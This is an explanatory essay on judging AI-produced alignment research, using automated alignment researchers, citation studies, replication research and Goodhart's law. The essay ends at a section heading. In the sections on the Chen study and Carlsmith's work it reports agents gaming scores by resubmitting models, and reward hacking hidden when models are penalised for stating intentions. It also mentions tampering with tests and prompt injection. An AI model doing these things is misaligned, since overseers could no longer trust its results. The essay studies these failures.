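# Judging AI-produced alignment research before its impact is known

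## What AI alignment researchers produce and what a reviewer must decide

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. For example, a chatbot may abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees (sycophancy), an assistant reading a web page may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the text (prompt injection), or a coding model may tamper with a program's tests instead of making the program work (reward hacking). Researchers look for training methods that reduce such behaviour, build tests that expose it, study the inner workings of models, and write arguments about how more capable systems might go wrong.

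AI agents now do some alignment research. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs experiments and reports the results. A team of AARs can produce results faster than people can read them. Someone still has to decide which results to trust, fund or build on, and has to do so well before anyone knows the work's later value. Later value means whether the work holds up, whether others build on it and whether it makes deployed systems safer.

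### What the agent hands over

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one such system, built largely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Five agents work in parallel on a single alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the other four have tried, chooses a method, and writes it up as a "mini-paper". A second AI model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains a small open model for about thirty minutes on one graphics processor, a separate program scores the trained model, and the cycle repeats.

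A reviewer receives a proposal, the code, a trained model, its scores and a short paper, though in this system the proposal and the paper are one document. Chen and colleagues reproduce an example on sycophancy. The plan is to take ordinary questions, let the model answer them, and add a stock rebuttal such as "Are you sure?" The model then writes two continuations, one that keeps its answer and one that gives in. A standard technique, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The hope is that a model trained to hold its position on these questions will also do so on other subjects.

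The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. For each benchmark the scoring program computes

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. A model that resisted pressure 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve any one of them scores zero.

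The mini-paper contains no results, because the agent writes it before training and the system then freezes the text. This sensibly prevents anyone from fitting the explanation to the numbers afterwards, but it leaves the reviewer to interpret the resulting number and work out how it bears on the mini-paper's argument.

### Correct, new, important

A reviewer has to decide separately whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and whether it matters. The same study illustrates each question.

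A high score does not establish correctness. Chen and colleagues warn that their best method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases that score upwards. Some agents also cheated. Monitoring confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, according to the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

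Of the sycophancy methods, 98% used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then tried to force more novelty by adding an AI judge that rejected any method it rated as too familiar. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for ideas from human researchers, but the method did worse in a later behavioural audit. On power seeking (a model taking resources or influence it does not need), the more novel method did much better. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are reason enough for a reviewer not to treat novelty as a sign that a method works.

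Importance is the hardest of the three to judge from the package. The benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that some failures are so rare or so recent that no benchmark for them exists. The revised title is also more modest than the first, omitting "reliably" and describing the alignment failures as "well-characterized".

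Research that reads as competent but adds nothing true, new or useful is filler; much of the literature calls it "slop".

How much each question matters depends on what the reviewer is about to do. Discarding a result risks only a missed discovery. Reading it takes some attention. Replicating it, which means running the experiment again independently, takes computing time and a person who understands the code. Building on it commits months of other people's work, which may be wasted if the result is false. The stakes are highest when a developer relies on the result to decide whether a new model is safe to release. A funder choosing the next project has good reason to care about novelty, but the developer has very little, since an old technique that works will do just as well. The developer needs to know whether the result holds for this particular model in the conditions it will meet.

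### How far anyone can check the work

Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places them on a spectrum.

A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer. One example is writing the code that runs a given sycophancy test.

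A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One example is judging whether a model changed its position in a long conversation because of the user's arguments or only because of pressure. A careful reader will still get most cases right.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which people make systematic errors of judgement. An example is deciding how much we can learn from an honesty test on today's model about whether a more capable successor will deceive its operators. Reviewers tend to err in the same direction, so adding more reviewers does not average out the errors.

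One package can contain all three. The AAR's score is crisp, but people chose the benchmarks after looking at about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each, and they had to judge whether the test really brought out the behaviour in question. The inference from a higher score to the claim that models trained this way will be more honest in use is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues find the same mixture in automated red teaming, where an agent attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The work looks crisp, but the agent keeps having to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. Anthropic deliberately chose a crisp problem for an earlier experiment, and its report, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concedes that most alignment problems are less neat.

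The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts whole pieces of research in a similar way. Reviewers can check empirical alignment research by experiment. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning hides reward hacking without removing it, which others can test by training another model. For conceptual research, reviewers have neither an experiment nor a formal proof to rely on when they must judge it, so they can only think about it and argue. Conceptual research includes attempts to define what makes something an agent, overall strategies, and many arguments that a system is safe.

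Whether research counts as empirical or conceptual depends on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as empirical because physicists could test its predictions. An experiment that measures the wrong thing also counts as empirical, as long as a further experiment could expose the mistake. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about evaluating empirical work, where science has a decent record, and much less hopeful about conceptual work, where disagreements tend to persist.

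Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. For a string theory textbook, the first means reading it and trying to follow the claims, and the second means asking who wrote it and how the publisher reviewed it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. The detail would not support the alibi if Bob could easily make it up.

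A clear abstract, a loss equation and a review of related work used to suggest that someone had spent weeks on a problem. Every mini-paper in the Anthropic study has them, with at least five references, because the template requires them. Carlsmith notes that a reviewer often has good evidence that human colleagues are trying to do honest work, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI. The natural substitute is the trace log, the full record of what an AI researcher tried, ran, discarded and reported.

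### The price of producing and the price of reviewing

An AAR in the August 2026 study cost roughly $4 an hour in API fees for running the underlying language model. The human researchers who contributed ideas received $150 an hour.

The gap looks wider per method. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, which cost at most $960. Chen and colleagues counted 163 methods from such a run on deception, or about $6 per method. At $150 an hour, $6 pays for less than two and a half minutes of a researcher's time. Having a researcher read each method for an hour would cost about $24,000 and take one person four working weeks.

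The $4 figure excludes the cost of the graphics processors on which the agents trained their models. Anthropic reported a cost of $22 per agent-hour, including model training, for its earlier experiment. At that rate, a method would cost about $32, the same as thirteen minutes of a researcher's time, so the imbalance is smaller but remains. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

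AI reviewers are also inexpensive to run, and the August system already used them to check that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. Those checks have clear criteria, unlike the decision about whether a method is worth someone's next three months of work. When people have to make that decision, Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of research to make them review quickly and miss more mistakes.

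### Why later correction may come too late

Most sciences can tolerate poor early judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon it, and the delay did physics no lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show how scientists usually recover from a wrong idea. They build on it, it fails, and they revise it.

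They doubt that alignment can count on this. Its results feed into what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is too low, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The error can also affect later models, because in the plans they examine, each generation of AI helps produce the safety evidence for the next. Carlsmith compares this with research on making models more capable, where a flawed result may waste a training run but the team can try again. After a flaw in the safety case for a dangerous system, the developer may get no second attempt, or get one only after serious harm.

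The argument is stronger for some outputs than for others. If a sycophancy fix for a two-billion-parameter model turns out to be useless, little work is lost and the mistake can be corrected in the ordinary way. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models' intentions tend to appear in what they write. They worry more when the model is more capable and when a result bears more directly on its release, and these are the cases where a reviewer most needs to be right early.

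### Telling a useful signal from a useless one

An early signal is anything a reviewer can observe before the value of the research is known, such as a review score, a forecast, or a test result. A lagging indicator, such as a citation count, changes only after that value has begun to show. An early signal is useful to the extent that it has predictive validity, meaning that it tracks a separately measured later outcome.

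Suppose a team of agents produces 100 methods, and ten of them will prove worth building on. The base rate, the share of outputs worth building on, is then 10%, so a reviewer choosing at random will pick a good method one time in ten.

Suppose the reviewer has two signals, each of which selects 20 of the 100 methods. The first is a held-out test, an evaluation that the researcher, human or AI, could not see or optimise against. Eight of the 20 methods it selects turn out to be good, which is 40%, or four times the base rate. Only two of the other 80 are good. The second signal is a rating of how well the paper reads. Two of the 20 methods it selects are good, the number expected by chance. Both signals produce a shortlist of the same length, so the reviewer can't tell which is better until the shortlists are compared with later outcomes.

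Such comparisons are scarce, and many don't measure the outcome that matters. Chen and colleagues found that as methods scored higher on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, they also did better in a separate behavioural audit. This is some evidence that the benchmark scores are informative, but the audit is also an early signal, and its link to behaviour in deployment still needs testing.

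Even with a good signal, the share of good methods on a shortlist depends on the base rate. The held-out test in the example selects eight of every ten good methods and 12 of every 90 poor ones. If there were 1,000 methods and still only ten good ones, the test would select eight good methods and 132 poor ones. The share of good methods on the shortlist would drop from 40% to about 6%, with no change in the test. Reviewers face this problem when agents produce ten times as many papers but no more good ideas.

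## How long citations take to reveal the value of research

A citation is a reference in one publication to an earlier one. Universities, funders and journals have long used citation counts to judge which research was worth doing, and a reviewer with a thousand papers to sort can look up the counts quickly. A count also combines the judgments of many researchers who found a paper relevant to their own work. But counts are a weak early signal, because every paper starts at zero and good papers take years to gather clearly more citations than the rest.

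### How a paper collects citations

Before a paper is cited, another researcher has to find it, do work that draws on it and write that work up. A journal may then take many months to review the new paper. Posting the new paper online as a preprint avoids the wait for a journal, but the work itself still takes time.

Yearly citations to a typical paper rise for a few years, peak and then steadily decline, as Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) describe in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. Part of the rise occurs because existing citations lead to new ones. In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price proposed that a paper's chance of gaining another citation is proportional to the number it already has, a process known as cumulative advantage. One plausible reason is that researchers find papers in the reference lists of other papers.

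Early citation counts can predict later ones without reflecting a paper's quality, which complicates any claim that they predict its later value. Suppose two equally good papers appear in the same month and one happens to get ten citations in its first year, putting it ahead of the other. It will probably stay ahead, even though it is no better.

Citations also measure only part of a paper's later value. They are the most direct evidence of whether others build on the work. They are weaker evidence that a result holds up, because people also cite papers to criticise them or to fill out a background section. A citation count alone can't show whether the research made any deployed system safer.

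### What the first years predict

Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, measured how soon a publication's long-run citation count can be predicted. They took 293,538 publications from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author based in Italy. They divided each publication's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. They used the score at various points in the first six years to predict the score after eleven years.

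The correlation with the eleven-year score was only 0.39 in the year of publication, but 0.72 two years later. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the eleven-year score that the earlier measure accounts for, which is about 15% in the year of publication and 52% two years later.

Abramo and colleagues also fitted regressions, which combine several predictors. The simplest used early citations and the paper's field. The fullest added the number of readers on Mendeley (a program researchers use to store and organise papers), the journal's impact factor (the average number of recent citations per paper), the number of authors, the paper's length, its funding and several other features. The table shows the share of variation in eleven-year impact that each regression accounted for.

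| Years after publication | Citations and field | Readership and other features added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 97.5% |

These percentages are much higher than the plain correlations would suggest, and they probably overstate the accuracy. The published degrees of freedom imply that the regressions had no intercept. If so, the percentages measure variation from zero instead of from the average, and simply predicting that papers receive some citations raises them. The late figures are also high because the eleven-year total includes the citations from the first six years, which were used to predict it.

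Comparing the columns still shows that the extra features help most in the publication year, when they add about nine percentage points. By the second year they add less than one. Readership is the most useful of them early on. In the publication year its weight in the full regression was slightly higher than that of citations (0.278 against 0.243), but by the sixth year citations had a weight of 0.976 and readership only 0.070. Readership doesn't account for all nine points, however, since adding the journal's impact factor alone produced about half the gain.

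A reviewer can therefore learn a good deal about a paper's eventual citation count by waiting two years, and can shorten the wait a little by tracking who saves the paper. The sample covers one country and every field from physics to the humanities, so the figures may not apply to machine learning, where preprints probably lead to earlier citations. The study also uses early citations to predict later ones, and even a perfect prediction would not show whether a paper was right. Any model trained to forecast citation counts has the same limit.

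### Papers that wait for decades

Some papers receive almost no attention for many years and then a great deal. In 2004 Anthony van Raan of Leiden University called these papers sleeping beauties. A famous example is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Its citations rose sharply about half a century later, once experimenters could test its claims.

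Ke and colleagues devised a score for this pattern, the beauty coefficient B, which compares a paper's actual citations with a straight line. Let c_t be the number of citations the paper receives in year t after publication, and let t_m be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a line from the first year's count to the peak, and call its height in year t ℓ_t. Then

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed over the years from t = 0 to t = t_m.

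Each term measures how far the paper falls below the line in that year. The denominator reduces the term if the paper is already receiving citations, and the "max" prevents division by zero.

If a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gaps are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0. Each nonzero gap is divided by 1, so B is 20. If the citations had instead grown steadily as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, every gap and B would be zero. For a paper with 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, the gaps are 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, the nonzero ones are divided by 2, and B is 6. When a paper gains most of its citations early, its yearly counts rise above the line and B can be negative.

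Ke and colleagues computed B for 22,379,244 papers that had been cited at least once. Most had low values, but the values ranged continuously up to 11,600, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The top 1% had a B of about 33 or more. The highest score belonged to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption in solutions, whose citations surged around 2002. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline.

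*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), a later study of physics, chemistry and engineering, instead sets thresholds. It counts papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. Of the 1,035,533 physics papers that met the first condition, 389 met the second, or about one in 2,700. In engineering and computer science, 367 of 1,155,532 did, or about one in 3,100. Raising the second threshold to 20 citations a year leaves only seven physics papers. If the threshold stays at five but the initial period is shortened to five years, the physics figure rises to 1,801 of 1,522,091, or about one in 850.

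The two studies disagree about how common delayed recognition is mainly because they count different things. Ke and colleagues give every cited paper a score, which even a modest late peak can raise. The paper in the first worked example has a B of 20, but it would fail van Raan's test if its citations stopped after the sixth year. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) put van Raan's original estimate at about 0.01% of papers and said that the 2015 analysis raised it at least a hundredfold. Any such multiple depends on the cutoff chosen for delayed recognition, and Ke and colleagues found no natural cutoff.

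### Why neglect is no mark of merit

Neglected papers rarely turn out to be discoveries ahead of their time. In van Raan's figures, only about one in 2,700 physics papers neglected for a decade went on to average at least five citations a year. Among 330,189 papers with no citations in their first ten years, three later reached that average. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield examined 450,000 papers indexed in 1980 and also concluded, in The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, that real examples are rare.

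The calculation leaves out papers with no citations. Of the 35.2 million papers in the database that Ke and colleagues used, 12.8 million had no recorded citation by the end of the study. Some were recent, and others may have received citations that the database missed, but most ignored papers will probably never attract much attention.

Some apparent sleeping beauties were never neglected. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a method for summarising large datasets with a few variables, appears from its citations to have been overlooked until 2002. But Works in Progress points out that statistics courses taught the method and researchers used it throughout the twentieth century without citing Pearson. The same could happen to an alignment technique that developers build into their training code, where it might improve every model they release without being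 cited.

The genuine cases suggest when patience is reasonable. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) notes that the physics papers near the top of the list analysed systems that could not be studied with the experiments of their day but could be with conceivable ones. Philip Wallace calculated the electronic properties of a single layer of graphite in 1947, and interest in the paper revived after 2003, when Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov discovered how to make such layers. Some alignment research is in a similar position because it concerns behaviour that models are not yet capable of. A reviewer can infer little about that work from a lack of citations, but still needs some other reason to think it is good.

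### Novel work takes longer

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested whether early citation counts are biased against unusual research. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair raised the paper's novelty score by 1 minus the similarity of the two journals. Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals, so a new pair of chemistry journals would add little compared with a new pair of a materials journal and a neuroscience journal.

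They applied this to 661,643 research articles from 2001 and followed the citations for 15 years. Of these articles, 89% made no new combination. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel and compared them with the papers that made no new combinations, allowing for differences in field, number of references and number of authors.

After 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field. When citations were counted over less than three years, their odds were lower than those of ordinary papers. Their advantage became statistically clear from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which made at least one new combination but were not in the top 1% for novelty, did worse than ordinary papers when citations were counted over less than five years and had a clear advantage only after nine.

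Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a cutting device inside an electron microscope to image brain tissue slice by slice. Nine of the 171 pairs of journals in its references were new. The method later helped researchers map connections between neurons, but the paper did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

The late success of highly novel papers came from other fields. They had 95% higher odds of being among the papers those fields cited most, but no significant advantage within their own field. A reviewer who consults only specialists in a paper's field may therefore miss some of the paper's value.

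A new pair of journals in a reference list is a crude measure of novelty, since a conventional paper may cite an unusual source and a brilliant one may cite only the usual ones. Wang and colleagues also counted a pair only if another paper used it again within three years. This removes trivial combinations, but it also selects for those that someone found useful, and it prevents a reviewer from computing the score at publication. They report that their main results hold under other definitions of the measure.

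Even if the estimate is right, the effect is small for someone choosing individual papers. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, 57% higher odds raise that chance to about 1.6%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited 10%. These findings, like the mixed results Chen and colleagues got when they forced their agents to be more original, are a reason not to reward novelty for its own sake. They are also a reason not to hold few citations in the first two years against an unusual paper.

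### Citations and failed replications

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three projects in which teams repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations in total than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. If citations tracked correctness, the papers that replicated should have had more.

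The gap did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read later papers that cited the failed results, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand had predicted fairly well which results would replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers may apply lower standards when a finding is interesting, though they say their data cannot show the cause.

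The result became well known in a distorted form. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), points out that the press release had turned 153 more citations into "153 times more". The post also questions classifying papers as replicable or non-replicable by whether one repeat experiment reached statistical significance. A failed attempt may be a false negative, and a second might succeed.

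Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that in the psychology project alone the gap was small and not significant. Raff (2022) argues in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* that the pooled result is unsound. The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In the data Raff examined, the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639, because a few papers had very high counts. Pooling fields with different citation habits worsened the problem. Raff could not reproduce the selection of 80 papers and worked with the 139 entries in the published data.

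Raff's own model, which separates the fields and follows citations year by year, shows no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers that others could reproduce received more citations. The machine-learning result is the closest to alignment research and is encouraging, but Raff chose to reproduce many of the papers out of personal interest. The result may also mean only that people cite methods they can get to work. Machine-learning papers that came with code also received more citations.

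Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, studied research quality in psychology and neuroscience using 190 replication attempts and 45,144 articles in which a program had checked the reported statistics for errors. Citation counts predicted accurate reporting, strong evidence and successful replication only weakly and inconsistently, and the relationship was sometimes negative.

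These studies give little reason to think that a high citation count makes a finding much more likely to be true, at least in the social sciences, though they do not establish that false findings attract more citations. When researchers tried to replicate positive results from 164 social and behavioural science papers, about 49% held up, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). A paper picked at random from that literature would therefore have roughly even odds of holding up, and Raff's results suggest that knowing its citation count would barely change those odds.

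Papers that fail to replicate lose citations slowly, and they keep most of them. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by an average of 14%, and that the decline grew over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change, but their data ran only to the end of 2019, between one and four years after the replications appeared, so the two findings are compatible.

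### Model releases come sooner

AI developers release new models faster than citations can show which research on the old ones was valuable. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with several other models in between. In the Italian data, citations become a fair guide after two years. If a team had published a safety method for Claude 3 on the day the model was released, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would both have been in use before those two years were over.

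Citations take longer to reveal the value of an unusual method, which may look weaker than average for its first three years. The delay matters less for basic findings that apply to many generations of models. A funder deciding which lines of research to support over a decade can reasonably look at citations to older work, but a developer deciding whether to release the next model can't wait for citations to become informative.

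Research by AI agents may receive no citations at all. Most of the mini-papers from Chen and colleagues' system will never be cited, however valuable they are, because nobody outside the project will read them.

### Two alignment ideas whose standing changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now a standard part of training chatbots, but its early results came from a very different setting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a model to predict the choices, then trained the agent to act in ways the model scored highly. With about an hour of a person's time, they could teach a simulated robot a new trick such as a backflip.

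The idea had readers from the start, so it was not a sleeping beauty, but its practical importance took almost five years to become clear. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November. As with the graphene paper, the method's value depended on something that came later, in this case a capable language model.

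Its success also shows why adoption and safety need separate measures. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes favoured a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. The technique that made chatbots more helpful probably also made them more sycophantic. The 2017 paper's citation count rises by one whether the citing paper reports this problem or uses the method successfully.

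Sparse autoencoders caught on much faster. They are used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model contains units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that these features were much easier to interpret than neurons in a very small language model. In May 2024, the company extended the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features. Many other groups also adopted the technique.

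In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity directly did better than one using the autoencoder's features. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not rule out other uses for them. Researchers were still arguing about autoencoders and single neurons in 2026.

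Citations in 2024 would have reflected the popularity of sparse autoencoders, but not whether their features would help with a safety task, because few people had yet tested the features against a simpler method on such a task. The DeepMind researchers made that comparison within 17 months of the first Anthropic paper, before even a two-year citation window had closed.

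## Why counts of papers and citations fail once papers are cheap

Citation counts take time to accumulate, and even then they can be misleading. Once universities and funders reward citations or the number of papers a person or laboratory publishes, researchers find ways to raise these counts without improving the research. Both counts were tolerable guides when every paper took someone weeks of work, but language models have removed much of that work.

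### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). It is now best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

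David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them.

Regressional Goodhart affects anyone who selects on a noisy measure. Suppose a paper's citations depend on its worth and on luck, which vary independently and by the same amount. If a paper has 40 more citations than average, about 20 of the extra citations are then due to worth and 20 to luck. A committee that awards a prize to the year's most-cited paper will usually overrate the winner, just as the top score in Chen and colleagues' experiment was probably too high for their best method. This is the easiest mechanism to correct for, because a reviewer who knows how noisy the measure is can mark the score down.

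Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure far outside the range in which it tracked value. Among scientists who publish between two and six papers a year, those with more papers may well be doing more research. But Professor Gao of Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal between 2004 and 2009, or about one a week. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) recounts that Gao's laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and submitting them to that journal. The structures may all have been real, but Gao did not do fifty times as much for science as a colleague with one paper a year.

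In causal Goodhart, two things are correlated because they share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful research teams have tended to write polished papers, but polishing a careless team's paper doesn't improve its experiments.

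Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming, such as buying a place in a paper's list of authors or agreeing to trade citations.

The damage depends on the size of the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that harm becomes more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that extreme mismatches are fairly common. Easily generated text probably lengthens the tail for paper counts, since one author can now have hundreds of papers and no findings.

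### Paying universities by the paper

From 1995, the formula Australia's government used to distribute part of its universities' research money included a count of their publications, regardless of quality. A refereed article earned a university the same amount wherever it appeared, and a book earned five times as much. Each article was worth A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, sorted scientific journals into quarters by average citations per paper and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. The table shows how much that share changed before and after universities began reporting their publications in 1993.

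| Journals by citation rate | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO received no money under the formula, and the trend in their output did not change at that time. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. This is good evidence that the formula raised output, especially in journals where papers were easier to publish.

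The effect on quality is much less clear. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth of 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. The formula did not yet count publications, so it can hardly have caused that fall, but Butler adds that the gap to ninth place kept widening afterwards. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer data series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded that Australian research had improved in both quality and quantity. Martin (2017) commented on the dispute in *When social scientists disagree*. Both sides accept that output rose.

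Butler's own table fits either reading, because the universities gained ground in the best journals too. Both sides also judge quality largely by citations, which are weak evidence that a result is right. The Australian case therefore shows that people respond to a count, but not whether the average paper got worse.

The count was also hard to remove. In 1999 the government proposed dropping it, arguing that it had probably increased the number of publications and lowered their quality. The universities' association objected, and the count stayed. More than half the universities, particularly smaller ones, were getting more than the formula's nominal 10% of their research money from publications.

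### Paying authors in cash

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. Quan and colleagues collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments for a single paper ranging from $30 to $165,000. The average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* reached $43,783 in 2016, about five times a professor's average annual salary. Almost all the policies based the payment on the journal's impact factor, so it depended very little on the paper's own merits.

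Quan and colleagues did not test whether the rewards increased output. China's international publications grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending grew more than 30-fold, which could explain the growth in publications even without the rewards.

Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan compared submissions to *Science* between 2000 and 2009 from countries with different incentives to publish. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) summarises their results. Cash bonuses were associated with 46% more submissions but no more published papers. Where publications brought money to the department, submissions rose by 24%, but publications did not increase. Where publications led to promotion, tenure or a higher salary, submissions rose by only 12% and publications by 34%.

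A reader objected that cash bonuses may simply be a symptom of wider pressure to publish, and a comparison between countries can't rule that out. The results also come from one unusually selective journal. They do suggest that the burden of a badly designed reward falls on editors, who had to deal with the extra submissions.

In February 2020 two Chinese ministries told institutions to stop paying cash bonuses for publishing papers and not to hire or promote people on counts alone (Nature Index, *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). The reform aimed to shift evaluation towards the content of research, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2025). *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) still counted a record 590,649 Chinese papers in 2020. It also found that some universities had replaced cash with points that staff could convert into salary at the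 end of the year, so the ban did not really test what happens when the incentive disappears.

Later figures give a mixed picture of quality. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Over the same period, field-adjusted citations to papers without foreign co-authors went from 15% below the world average to about 1% above it. Some of that rise may come from citations by the growing number of Chinese papers. Nature's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (2024) counted more than 17,000 retraction notices since January 2021 for papers with Chinese co-authors. These findings are compatible because the average paper can improve even as the number of very poor papers grows.

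### Paper mills and traded citations

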